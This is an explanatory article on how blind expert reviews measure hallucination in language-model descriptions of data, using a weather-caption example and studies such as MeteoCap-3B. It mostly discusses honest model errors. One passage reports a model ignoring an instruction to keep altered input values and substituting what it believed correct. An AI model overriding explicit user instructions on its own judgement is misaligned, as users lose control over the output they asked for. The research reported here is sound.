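# Measuring hallucination in machine-generated descriptions of data: blind expert review, its criteria and its reliability

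## How experts are asked to check a model's description of data

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, how to continue any text it receives. People now use these models to describe data such as a weather station's measurements from last week, overnight changes in a patient's pulse or a table of export figures. Researchers call this task data-to-text generation, and it is older than today's models. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) lists uses that include writing weather forecasts from measurements over time, match reports from basketball statistics and captions from charts. A description of a few sentences is a caption, and a longer one is a report. The numbers it describes are the source data.

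Machine-generated descriptions are useful because people can read them instead of the data. Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) note in *CaTS-Bench* that analysts, policymakers and journalists rarely look through raw sequences; they read a summary first and then decide whether to investigate further. Readers are therefore unlikely to notice when a description is wrong, so someone else has to compare a sample of descriptions with the data. In a blind expert review, specialists do this without knowing which system wrote which text. They flag false statements (hallucinations) and grade each text on one or more scales.

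### From numbers to sentences

The model receives the source data as text, for instance as comma-separated values or a nested list of named fields, together with an instruction such as "write a weather report". The input can be long. In the dataset Song and colleagues used, an average weather record was about 3,300 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the data, the instruction, the words already written and the model's training. This procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the numbers, although engineers can add tools and checking steps that do.

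A model describing data draws on both the input and its memory. Memory usually helps, for example by letting the model recognise "hPa" as a unit of pressure, but it sometimes conflicts with the input. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models deliberately altered facts. One model, told that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013, wrote the historically correct year, 1620, despite an instruction to keep every value exactly. This case is not typical. Across all the matched items, altered facts lowered the faithfulness of the texts by only 0.05 on a five-point scale.

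Error rates depend heavily on the model and the input. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zdeněk Kasner and Ondřej Dušek in which 76 to 86% of the texts from several small open models, now old, contained at least one error, though the prose was generally fluent. The two largest models that Kochelka and colleagues tested scored 4.9 or better out of 5 for faithfulness, but their inputs contained only one to nine simple facts, far less data than 3,300 tokens of weather readings.

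The example used throughout is a weather station's record of 24 hours. Temperature falls from 12.4 to 3.1 °C, mostly between 14:00 and 16:00. Pressure reaches a low of 1002 hPa at 14:00. Rainfall is zero all day. A model writes this caption: "Temperature fell steadily from 12.4 to 3.1 °C. A cold front passed in the afternoon, bringing heavy rain. Pressure reached its lowest point, 1002 hPa, at 14:00."

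Every figure in the caption is right, but the heavy rain is false. "Steadily" is at best a poor word for a drop that mostly happened in two hours, and reviewers might disagree about whether to accept it. The cold front is even harder to judge. Thermometers and barometers do not record fronts, but sudden cooling just after a pressure minimum closely resembles what a station records when a front passes, and a meteorologist might well have drawn the same conclusion. The front may also explain the rain. Weather writing often mentions the two together, so a model that has just written "cold front" is more likely to mention rain next.

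### Why the errors are hard to see

A reader without the record at hand would have no reason to doubt that caption. The false clause has the same grammar and calm tone as the true ones, and the exact figures on either side make it more believable. Weather reports can fail in the same way on a larger scale. Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zephyrus-R1* that a fluent report may seem plausible while missing the most important event or getting its cause wrong.

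Tone can affect how many errors reviewers find. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write the same kinds of text under different hidden instructions, some asking for an authoritative manner and some for a cautious one. Paid online workers marked the errors, and the researchers then carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the text was assertive. This comparison relies on the researchers' own judgement, which they admit is not strictly unbiased, and the workers were not specialists. The result may still apply to weather captions, which almost always state readings without hedging.

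Readers also miss errors when they are looking for them. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 volunteers a picture for six seconds, then a model's sentence about it, word by word, and asked whether the two matched. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error. The volunteers answered correctly 84% of the time. They caught 86 to 91% of the false sentences, depending on the type of error, so they must also have rejected a fair number of true ones. Scalp electrodes recorded stronger brain responses to false words that a volunteer caught than to true words, within about the first 300 milliseconds, but found no such increase for false words that the volunteer missed. Zhu and colleagues infer that the missed errors never triggered the usual process of checking. The volunteers had to work from memory, since the picture was gone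 by the time the sentence appeared. Reviewers would probably do better with the data in view, which is a good reason to keep it there while they check the description.

### The steps of a blind review

A review begins by sampling records. Experts are slow and expensive, so they read only a few hundred texts, though a system may have written millions. A random sample gives every record the same chance of being included. Some researchers deliberately sample differently. Kochelka and colleagues balanced their 540 annotated texts by model, language and provisional faithfulness score so that good texts would not dominate the sample. This suited their aim of tuning a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output), but the share of bad texts in such a sample is a poor estimate of the share among all the texts.

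Every system in the comparison then describes the same records, because if one described calm days and another described storms, a difference in their error rates might be due to the weather.

Next, the organisers remove the names of the systems and shuffle the texts. In a study by Yu and colleagues, three meteorologists all labelled the same 100 claims, a claim being the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. Some claims came from human forecasters at the US National Weather Service, so the meteorologists did not know whether a model had written a given claim, let alone which of the three models. They checked each claim against another report about the same weather, not against the measurements. Such concealment could fail if reviewers recognised a model's writing. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, 35 people tried to tell model-written captions from ones that humans had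 rewritten, and were right 41% of the time, no better than guessing. However, the rewritten captions had started as model drafts, which made the task harder than telling a model from a forecaster.

The reviewer now sees the text beside the data. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) showed annotators the input facts with the outputs of all three systems together. Hosking and colleagues showed two outputs at a time, because they expected five full texts to tire annotators. The form of the data also matters. A week of hourly readings of five variables is 840 numbers, and few people can see a trend in that many without a chart. In the running example, a temperature curve would show that "steadily" is wrong, but a summary listing only the highest and lowest values would not.

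Reviewers then give their verdicts, usually of two kinds. One is a flag, a yes-or-no judgment of whether the text contains a false statement. For the other, reviewers mark the exact words at fault, choose a category and give a reason. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied this method in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. Their categories for descriptions of data include "contradictory" and "not checkable". A reviewer using these two categories might mark "bringing heavy rain" as contradictory, giving the zero rainfall as the reason, and the cold front as not checkable.

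In *Optimizing Multi-Agent Weather Captioning via Text Gradient Descent*, Liu (2026) asked five meteorology experts to use a written rubric to grade captions from 1 to 10 for statistical accuracy, physical coherence, meteorological relevance and overall quality. An overall grade alone would not replace the flags. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, refusals to answer lowered overall scores the most, and factual errors lowered them comparatively little. To check that annotators were paying attention, the study also included decoys, which were texts the same model had written for a different input. Annotators rated the decoy below the text next to it more than 97% of the time.

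Finally, the organisers have to combine the reviewers' verdicts into one result. For scores they usually take an average, as in Liu's study. Flags and labels need a rule. Yu and colleagues used the majority label from their three meteorologists and recorded the claim as neutral where all three differed. The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose three of eight reviewers flag a caption whose only fault is the word "steadily". Under a majority rule, the caption counts as clean. If one flag is enough, it counts as a hallucination, and if the organisers average the flags, it counts as 0.375 of a hallucination.

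### The MeteoCap-3B study

*Spectral-Aware Text-to-Time Series Generation with Billion-Scale Multimodal Meteorological Data* (Zhang, March 2026) applied this kind of review to weather captions. The paper introduced MeteoCap-3B, a collection of about three billion weather observations from more than 30,000 stations between 1991 and 2025. It pairs about a hundred million records of temperature, pressure, humidity, wind speed and precipitation with captions that average 45 words. Zhang wanted the captions in order to train a model that generates a plausible series of measurements from a sentence. False captions do lasting harm here, because a model trained on dry days labelled "heavy rain" will learn to associate that phrase with dry weather.

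Zhang's captioning system, MACC (Multi-agent Collaborative Captioning), analyses the record before writing captions and checks them afterwards. First, a language model uses statistical tools to detect trends, sudden changes and regular cycles in the record, and lists them as features. A second step matches those features against stored rules of climatology and attaches tags; for example, a sharp fall in temperature with rising pressure suggests a cold front. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini-3-Flash) then each write a candidate caption from the record and the tags, in different styles. A fourth, DeepSeek V3, compares the candidates with the features and returns any that fail, with comments, for rewriting. Its instructions include a case very close to the running example, in which a caption describing heavy rainfall is rejected because the record shows zero precipitation.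 Human experts then check the quality of the captions, and Zhang reports that 94.2% passed.

Zhang sampled 400 instances at random and obtained captions from MACC, GPT-4o and Claude-4.5. Eight PhD-level meteorology experts evaluated the captions independently and blind, on three criteria. The hallucination rate measured factual contradictions. The experts also scored physical consistency and informativeness from 1 to 5.

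| System | Hallucination rate | Physical consistency (mean ± standard deviation) | Informativeness (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 3.12 ± 0.45 | 3.45 ± 0.38 |
| Claude-4.5 | 18.2% | 3.35 ± 0.41 | 3.68 ± 0.42 |
| MACC | 3.8% | 4.82 ± 0.15 | 4.65 ± 0.22 |

MACC's hallucination rate is less than a sixth of GPT-4o's and about a fifth of Claude-4.5's, and it leads on both scales by roughly a point or more. GPT-4o is both a rival and one of MACC's three writers, so for that model at least, the comparison is between a model on its own and the same model with tools, other models and a checker. Zhang concludes that MACC improves factual reliability and physical validity more than simply stacking several models would.

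The review takes up one paragraph and one table in a paper that is mainly about the time-series model, and some details are missing. Zhang does not report how often the eight experts agreed with one another or give confidence intervals for the hallucination rates. Zhang also does not define the points on the rating scales, such as what separates a 3 from a 4, or explain how the experts divided the captions. With 400 instances and three systems, there were presumably 1,200 captions. If all eight experts read every caption, there were 9,600 readings; if they split the captions evenly without overlap, each expert read 150 and each caption had only one reader.

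Comparable studies do report some of these details. Liu reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yu and colleagues report the agreement between each pair of their meteorologists. They also give written descriptions of five levels for every scale in the rubric that their judge models apply to whole reports. Kochelka and colleagues give 95% intervals for their average scores.

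### From 3.8% to a statement about the system

Going from "blind experts flagged 3.8% of the captions" to "the system invents facts in about 4% of its descriptions, fewer than its rivals" requires at least six premises. The finding covers what eight people did with one sample, whereas the conclusion extends to how the system behaves on records that nobody reviewed. The conclusion is easy to mistake for a plainer wording of the finding.

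1. The flag means what readers mean by hallucination. Zhang's experts looked for factual contradictions. Someone who hears that a system "invents facts" may also be thinking of the cold front, which the record neither confirms nor refutes.

2. The unit is the one that matters. A rate can count captions, sentences or claims. The running example is one faulty caption out of one, but only one of its three sentences is plainly false.

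3. The scales measure what they name. A 4.82 for physical consistency has to reflect the physics and not, say, the polish of the prose. The figure of 4% does not itself rest on this premise. What does rest on it is the impression that the other 96% are sound.

4. The reviewers were impartial and competent. They could not tell whose caption they were reading, or it made no difference to them, and they knew enough to notice an error when the record showed one.

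5. Others would agree. Eight different meteorologists, given the same captions and the same records, would have flagged much the same ones.

6. The sample is large and representative enough. If the rate counts captions, 3.8% of 400 is about 15 captions, and those 15 have to stand for a collection of a hundred million. They also have to stand for its different kinds of weather. Zhang classes 60% of the collection as steady, 30% as transitional and 10% as volatile, the class with the extreme events, so a random draw of 400 would contain only about 40 volatile records.

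## What counts as a hallucination when the subject is data

Some researchers define hallucination more broadly than others, and the definition a review's organisers choose determines whether the cold front and the word "steadily" in the example caption count as hallucinations. A narrower definition can halve the hallucination rate for the same texts.

### How a description can depart from its data

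A claim is contradicted when the source data show it to be false. If a caption reports heavy rain and the rainfall column contains only zeros, any reviewer can see the contradiction. Other cases take expertise. In Zhang's example, a caption reports heavy rain although the humidity sensor reads low, so the reviewer has to know that heavy rain and dry air rarely occur together.

An unsupported claim is one that the source data neither confirm nor refute. If the caption had mentioned thunder at noon, that claim would have been unsupported, because the data cover only temperature, pressure and rainfall. Some unsupported claims are true. Song and colleagues give an example in their instructions to the models they use as judges. The data contain a television actor's name and date of birth, and the text calls the actor "popular" and "Indian". The data cover neither popularity nor nationality, though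 the nationality may well be right.

The same text contains the phrase "used to be", which suggests, with no basis in the data, that the actor is dead. Such wording leads readers to a false belief without stating it. "Steadily" is also misleading, because readers will picture a gradual decline rather than a sudden drop. Sometimes the surrounding sentences mislead readers. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, give the example of a computer-written basketball report in which a passage about the Memphis Grizzlies mentions that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team.

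The cold front is an inference that needs domain knowledge. Strictly speaking, it is unsupported, but the evidence for it is far better than the evidence for thunder. Zhang's rule for cold fronts requires rising pressure as well as a sharp fall in temperature, but the worked example in the same prompt bases "cold front" on a downward temperature trend and a sharp anomaly, with no mention of pressure. A reviewer who accepts inferences in principle still has to decide whether each one is strong enough.

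An omission is something that the description leaves out, such as how most of the cooling took only two hours. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, do not treat omissions as accuracy errors, because a 300-word text cannot convey a thousand data points. Song and colleagues exclude them too. Kochelka and colleagues did penalise them, which was reasonable because their inputs were short and the models had to describe them in full. Omissions affect accuracy when they change the meaning of what remains. A caption that called the day "mild, with a high of 12.4 °C" and never mentioned the fall to 3.1 °C would be misleading, even if literally defensible. Kasner and colleagues allow for this by defining "misleading" to include true statements that leave out important information.

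### True to the data or true to the world

If leaves had blocked the rain gauge and it did pour that afternoon, the caption would contradict its data but describe the weather correctly. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately created such conflicts. The model that corrected the date of the Battle of White Mountain also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. Some readers would welcome the correction, even though it broke the instructions.

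Thomson and Reiter judge against the world. They discuss a report which ends by announcing that the Phoenix Suns will play their next game away to the Boston Celtics. The system had no information about the next fixture, so the sentence is, in their words, "pure hallucination". Even so, if the Suns really did play in Boston next, they would not count an error, although the system would have been right only by luck. (In the annotated report where this fixture appears, the luck did not hold: the Suns were at home to Sacramento.)

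Thomson and colleagues prefer to check a text against the world rather than the input data, mainly so that correct inferences are not marked as errors. If the data record only that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home, the game almost certainly took place in Memphis. A reviewer who judges strictly against the data must mark "in Memphis" as an error every time, while one who judges against the world marks it only in the rare cases when the league moved the game. Thomson and colleagues add that likely but uncertain insights account for much of a text's advantage over a table or graph. Checking against the world is also more practical, because annotators who know the sport can check facts on websites they already use, without working out whether each true fact was in the system's input. Different systems may also receive different inputs, and it may be impossible to say what input a system had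 if it searches the internet.

On the other hand, a system that makes up fixtures will sometimes guess correctly, and a reviewer who excuses those guesses will overrate it, because a correct guess doesn't make the next one more reliable. Facts outside the data are also harder to check in some fields than in others. Basketball has excellent public records, but a remote weather station's own readings may be the only surviving record of an afternoon there in 1994. The purpose of the text matters too. Zhang's captions are meant to train a model that must learn which words go with which readings, and a remark about thunder doesn't help with that, even if it is true.

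Thomson and colleagues had annotators check 40 basketball reports written by people and found an average of 3.25 uncheckable statements in each, compared with about one in each report from three neural systems. The human writers had first-hand information and knew the teams' histories. If uncheckable statements count as hallucinations, people hallucinated about three times as often as the systems, although they made far fewer errors of every other kind (1.58 per report against 16 to 23). Thomson and colleagues also observe that the systems' uncheckable statements were almost always false, since the systems had no data to base them on. An uncheckable statement is therefore a much worse sign in a machine's text than in a journalist's, but blind reviewers cannot allow for this because they do not know which they are reading.

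For station records, the data seem a better standard than the actual weather, provided that reviewers accept what a competent meteorologist would infer from the same numbers. Reviewers could then accept a mention of a cold front but flag a mention of thunder, even if it did thunder, because thunder can't be inferred from those numbers.

### The category lists in use

Organisers can leave part of this argument for later by asking reviewers to sort errors into categories, which lets anyone recalculate the rate under a different definition. *EarthAlign* (2026), a project on captions for weather and natural disasters, uses one of the longest lists of categories, with separate checks for causes and for unsupported modifiers.

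| Study | Texts | Categories or criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Reiter | Basketball reports | Incorrect number, incorrect name, incorrect word, context error, not checkable, other |
| Kasner and colleagues | Weather forecasts, phone descriptions, football reports | Contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive, other |
| Song and colleagues | Texts from five domains, including weather | Incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading, other |
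| *EarthAlign* | Captions for weather and disasters | Date or time, location, event, trigger or cause, unsupported added detail, unsupported modifiers, weather or climate focus, clarity |
| Zhang | Weather captions | Factual contradictions only |

A reviewer would probably mark "steadily" as an incorrect word under the first list, misleading under the next two, and an unsupported modifier under the fourth. Under the first three, the reviewer would mark the cold front "not checkable", unless they judged the description against the world and had a weather map for that day.

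A long list of criteria can also mix falsehood with other faults. In the *EarthAlign* audit, one trained graduate annotator checked 440 captions, and a caption passed only if it met all eight criteria. The most common failure was poor focus, with seven cases, and several of those captions focused on drownings or transport accidents more than on the weather. Wrong locations accounted for six cases, unsupported modifiers and wrong causes for two each, and unsupported added detail for one. The overall pass rate would therefore be a poor guide to how often the captions were untrue.

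Judges can disagree about which category an error belongs to, even when the list of categories is short. Song and colleagues had two judge models mark errors in the same 48 weather texts. GPT-5.1 classed 20 passages as not checkable and 7 as misleading, while Gemini-2.5-Pro classed 1 as not checkable and 57 as misleading.

### How the definition moves the rate

The definition of hallucination can change the rate measured on a single set of texts. In *COACH meets QUORUM*, Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) evaluated COACH, a program that uses a language model to advise cancer patients and survivors on the basis of their app diaries. Its answers combine claims about the diary with contextual statements, which are supposed to come from a Dutch cancer information site. Two developers compared 31 contextual statements with the passages that COACH had retrieved from the site, and found that 22%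 went beyond them. Some of these were fairly innocent, such as advice to eat protein-rich food that gave nuts or yoghurt as examples when the source did not. When the developers stopped counting such cases, the rate fell to 11%. The difference is only three or four statements, but each percentage alone would give a reader a different impression of the program.

COACH's 22% leaves out another group of errors. The developers judged 79% of 66 claims about the diaries to be consistent with the data. Under QUORUM, their evaluation scheme, the other 21% fall under "faithfulness", even though some of them reported patterns that did not exist. Zhang's definition is almost the reverse, since it covers only factual contradictions. Comparing COACH's 22% with MACC's 3.8% would therefore mean comparing advice that lacked a source with statements that contradicted the readings.

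Taken literally, "factual contradictions" excludes many invented details. A caption could add thunder to a rainy hour, or clear skies to a dry one, without contradicting any reading in Zhang's records. "Steadily" might not count as a contradiction either. Zhang does not explain how the experts treated such cases, and some may have flagged them anyway or lowered the caption's score for physical consistency. The automatic checker inside MACC applies a broader rule than the one stated for the experts, because it looks for events that the data do not support.

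The 3.8% is therefore evidence about how often MACC contradicts its data. If the experts applied the definition literally and correctly, the share of captions with any invented fact is at least that high, and possibly much higher. The comparison with the rivals is also less certain under a broader definition. MACC gives its writers tags such as "convective instability", which encourage interpretation, so its captions may contain more claims that go beyond the readings than plain captions from GPT-4o. It is just as possible that GPT-4o invents more, because it lacks the tags and the checker, and which is true cannot be determined from the published figures.

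A narrow definition misses more errors in some subjects than in others. In the texts that Song and colleagues selected for human evaluation, GPT-5.1 marked 204 errors in weather reports, of which 82% were incorrect facts. It marked 40 in short descriptions of people, places and other entities, of which only a quarter were incorrect facts. The contrast is large, but these are not natural proportions, because the researchers chose the inputs to cover every category.

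The effect of the definition probably also depends on the quality of the writer. Thomson and Reiter found 418 errors in 21 machine-written basketball reports, and only 25 were context errors or uncheckable statements. In the human-written reports that Thomson and colleagues studied, uncheckable statements made up two thirds of what the annotators marked. When a writer gets most of the plain facts right, disputed cases make up a larger share of what annotators mark. This may make a system's contradiction rate of 3.8% more sensitive to the definition than GPT-4o's 24.5%.

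### Causal stories that outrun the sensors

Explanations of why something happened are especially likely to go beyond the data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, call this "epistemic overreach", meaning that an explanation implies more than the available evidence can justify, even if nothing in it is demonstrably false. They picked 829 days from three collections of phone and wearable data from American college students. On each of these days, a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. They then had three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, explain each day.

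Each model explained the same day six times, once for each combination of three amounts of evidence and two prompts. The smallest amount covered only activity, sleep and mood. The second added signals such as phone use, and the third also added context such as location or the academic calendar. The open prompt asked what might have caused the unusual day. The bounded prompt told the model to keep to the evidence, acknowledge missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty. The models produced 14,922 explanations in total. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it named a cause that the evidence did not support. The score is the proportion of "yes" answers.

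With the open prompt, average scores in the three collections ranged from 0.139 to 0.168, or a little over two faults per explanation. A score of 0.15 does not mean that 15% of the explanations overreached. Most of the faults were in causal claims, where the averages were 0.295 to 0.394. There were almost no errors in the order of events. Typically, the model described the unusual day correctly and then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. The bounded prompt lowered the overall averages to between 0.083 and 0.098.

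Extra evidence helped less dependably. It lowered open-prompt scores in two collections but barely changed them in the third (0.170 with the least evidence, 0.168 with the most). That collection included students' own classes and deadlines, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that these details gave the models material for plausible stories without establishing any cause.

These scores depend heavily on the judge model. Two of the researchers scored 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached, but that comparison tests the questions more than the judge. Weather captions could well contain fewer causal claims, because the open prompt asked for a cause and a caption request may not.

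The point about cautious wording carries over best. "This may reflect stress" is still unsupported if the data contain no evidence of stress. In the running example, "a cold front may have passed" is a fair statement of what the readings suggest. "It may have brought heavy rain" is no better than the original statement, because the gauge recorded no heavy rain.

### Rounding, trend words and specialist terms

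Rounding is usually harmless. Song and colleagues tell their judges not to count rounded values as errors, so the judges would accept "about 12 °C" for 12.4 °C. But a small difference can matter near a threshold. Thomson and colleagues point out that if a basketball player took nine rebounds, reporting ten may be a worse error than reporting eight, because ten counts towards a "double-double", a recognised mark of a good game. Rounding 0.4 °C down to zero could mislead in the same way, by suggesting a frost.

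Trend words are harder to judge because they have no exact values. Zhou and colleagues show a model's caption saying that an index "increased steadily", although it had dipped in 2014 and declined after 2017. That caption nearly contradicts the data. In the running example, the temperature may have fallen all day, but at very different speeds. A reviewer could accept "steadily" there if they take it to mean "without reversing", but not if they take it to mean "at an even rate".

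Organisers have had limited success in fixing such meanings in advance. Ng and colleagues drew up a list of definitions for ambiguous terms, but the two developers still disagreed over words such as "few" and "often". Annotators can also disagree over specialist terms. Some of Thomson and Reiter's annotators took a basketball team's "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two, so they disagreed about whether a sentence praising the frontcourt was true. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped it, partly because annotators who already knew the word might not look it up.

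## What a hallucination rate is a rate of

Zhang does not state whether MACC's 3.8% is a percentage of captions, sentences or claims. The same errors produce very different percentages depending on the unit, so the choice affects how reliable a system looks and how far ahead of its rivals it seems.

### Four ways to count the same errors

The simplest hallucination rate is the share of descriptions that contain any error. Researchers who study image captions have used it for years. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), for instance, measured the percentage of captions that mentioned an object absent from the picture. For a test set described in *ALOHa* (2024), trained experts marked every invented word in 400 machine-written captions, and a caption with at least one such word counted as a hallucination.

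A hallucination rate can also be the share of sentences that contain a hallucination. *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a test for programs that detect hallucinations, labels each sentence in its image captions. Most of the captioning models got most sentences right, so the researchers needed a great many sentences to collect enough errors to study.

Yu and colleagues use a smaller unit, the claim. Song and colleagues count errors per description, which gives an average rather than a share, so the figure can be greater than 1.

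The running example shows how far these counts can diverge. Its three sentences make about seven claims:

1. The temperature started at 12.4 °C.
2. It ended at 3.1 °C.
3. It fell steadily.
4. A cold front passed in the afternoon.
5. Heavy rain fell.
6. The lowest pressure was 1002 hPa.
7. The lowest pressure came at 14:00.

A strict reviewer, who flags everything the data do not clearly support, would flag claims 3, 4 and 5, while a lenient reviewer, who flags only what the data plainly contradict, would flag only claim 5.

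| Count | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with any error | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Sentences with any error | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Claims in error | 3 of 7 (43%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Errors per description | 3 | 1 |

So the hallucination rate of this one caption ranges from 14% to 100%. The top row is the same for both reviewers only because the mention of heavy rain alone makes the caption faulty. Across many captions they would differ there too, since the only fault in some would be a word like "steadily".

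The boundaries of the smaller units are also partly arbitrary. If the model had put a full stop after "afternoon" and given the rain its own sentence, the lenient sentence rate would drop from 33% to 25%, although the caption would be no more accurate. The boundaries of claims are even more arbitrary, because nobody has marked where one claim ends and the next begins. A reviewer could treat the two temperatures as one claim and the two facts about pressure as another, which would leave five claims and a lenient rate of 20%. Another reviewer might add an eighth claim, that the front caused the rain. That claim is also false because there was no rain, so the same mistake would be counted twice.

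Models also differ in how they split a text into claims. Yu and colleagues had three judge models extract the claims from the same 2,955 weather reports. On average, Gemma extracted 10.3 claims per report, GPT-OSS 11.7 and Mistral 16.6.

### From claims to captions

A simple formula links the claim rate to the description rate. Suppose that each claim has the same probability *p* of being false, and that one claim's being false makes no other claim more or less likely to be false. Each claim is then true with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* claims in a description are true with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that the description contains at least one false claim is therefore

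1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

To go the other way, from a description rate *P* to a claim rate, the formula becomes *p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*k*).

Suppose that Zhang's figures are shares of captions and that each caption makes four claims. GPT-4o's 24.5% then corresponds to errors in 6.8% of claims. A report of twelve claims has as many claims as three such captions, so its chance of containing no error is 0.755 × 0.755 × 0.755, or 43%, and 57% of such reports would contain at least one error.

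| System | Captions with an error | Claims in error, at four per caption | Twelve-claim reports with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 6.8% | 57% |
| Claude-4.5 | 18.2% | 4.9% | 45% |
| MACC | 3.8% | 1.0% | 11% |

Based on the same 98 faulty captions, a reader could describe GPT-4o as wrong in 7% of what it writes or in more than half of its reports. GPT-4o's hallucination rate is about seven times MACC's when measured by claim, but about five times when measured by report.

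The figure of four claims per caption is an assumption, and it may be low. The running example contains seven claims in 27 words. At that density, a caption of average length in Zhang's collection (45 words) would contain about twelve claims, and GPT-4o's hallucination rate per claim would be 2.3%.

The formula also shows why measuring the share of descriptions that contain an error favours systems that write little. If two systems each get 2% of their claims wrong, but one makes four claims per caption and the other twelve, errors will appear in 8% of the first system's captions and 22% of the second's. A reviewer who sees only those figures will think the first system far more accurate. Zhang does not report the length of each system's captions in the expert review. MACC's captions scored highest for informativeness, which makes it less likely that MACC did best by writing less, but a count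 of the claims in each system's captions would have shown whether it did.

### When errors come in clusters

False claims are rarely independent. A model that misreads the rainfall column may report heavy rain, wet roads and clearing skies in the evening. Some records are harder to describe than others, so errors may be more common in the captions for stormy days.

Suppose 100 captions make four claims each and 27 of the 400 claims are false, which is close to GPT-4o's 6.8%. If the false claims fall at random, they will affect about 25 captions. If they are concentrated in as few captions as possible, they will affect seven, and if no caption has more than one, they will affect 27. The same claim rate could therefore mean that anywhere from 7% to 27% of captions contain a false claim. Conversely, a caption rate of 24.5% could mean that anywhere from 6.1% to 24.5% of claims are false.

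Clustering matters even more for predictions about longer texts. Suppose GPT-4o completely misread about a quarter of the records and described the rest perfectly. Its rate would be 24.5% for both captions and twelve-claim reports, because a longer report on a record it had read correctly would still contain no errors. The 57% in the table would then be more than twice the true figure. Reviewers can't tell from the caption rate alone whether errors cluster this way, so they would have to record how many errors each faulty caption contains.

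The share of descriptions with an error is not a useful measure for long texts by weak systems, because nearly all of them have one. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to count errors in weather reports. The average was 2.53 per report for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, and 16.66 for a much smaller Qwen3 model that they had trained on other kinds of data. If errors fell at random, about 92% of the first model's reports and practically 100% of the second's would contain at least one, a small difference given that the first model made less than a sixth as many errors. The choice between the share and the average matters much less when errors are rare. At an average of 0.04 errors per caption, just under 4% of captions would contain at least one.

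### Which unit the 3.8% probably has

Zhang's published rates of 24.5%, 18.2% and 3.8% are weak evidence that the unit is the caption. With 400 captions per system, a share of captions has to be a multiple of 0.25%. The rates fit 98 captions (24.5%), 73 (18.25%) and 15 (3.75%), rounded to one decimal place as many programs would round them. Three unrelated figures would all fit by chance roughly one time in ten. The fit also suggests that each caption received a single yes-or-no verdict, because averaging several experts' flags would usually give percentages that aren't multiples of 0.25%.

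If the 3.8% were a share of claims instead, the conclusion that MACC "invents facts in about 4% of its descriptions" would greatly understate the rate. By the formula, 14% of captions with four claims and 37% of captions with twelve would contain a contradiction.

### Marking every error: the 2020 protocol

A yes-or-no verdict on each caption is quick, but it cannot show how many errors the caption contains or where they are. Thomson and Reiter designed their 2020 protocol to mark every error in a text. They tested it on 21 basketball stories, averaging 289 words, generated by three neural systems that other researchers had published between 2017 and 2020.

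The researchers recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and admitted only highly rated workers with an American bachelor's degree. To qualify, candidates had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a story the researchers had already checked. Of the eighteen people who tried, ten made no real effort, four fell short, and one passed but took no further work, which left three annotators.

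The three annotators each read all 21 stories. They marked every error in a Word document, gave it a category and a correction, and added an explanation where it helped. Requiring a correction is a useful check because the annotator has to look up the right number. Thomson and Reiter also tried five annotators per text, but the extra two changed the results little and cost more.

When annotators could mark a mistake in more than one way, they had to choose the way that gave the fewest errors. For example, a story might say that Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds, when those were Solomon Hill's figures. An annotator could mark both numbers as wrong, which makes two errors, or only the name, which makes one.

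This rule is hard to follow. Thomson and colleagues describe a sentence about "Dwyane Dragic", a player who does not exist. One annotator took the sentence to be about Goran Dragić, who played for the other team, and marked seven errors. Another took it to be about Lou Williams and marked nine. To follow the rule, each would have had to work through every possible reading of the sentence. A reviewer counting faulty sentences would not have had to choose a reading, since the sentence is wrong either way.

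Finally, the researchers merged the three sets of marks by hand, going with the majority and ignoring trivial differences such as whether someone had highlighted "the" before a team's name. They also enforced their own counting rules, so if a story gave a score as 30-20 and both numbers were wrong, they counted two errors even if an annotator had marked only one. No rule covered some cases, such as a story saying that a player who had started the game and played badly "led the bench", which some annotators counted as one error and others as two.

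The 418 errors on the final list average about 20 per story, or one every 14 or 15 words. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 were wrong names and 80 were other wrong words. Each story cost about $30 in payments and fees, plus half an hour of a researcher's time. At the same price per word, marking 1,200 captions of 45 words would cost about $5,400, and meteorologists would presumably charge more than the $20 an hour that these workers earned.

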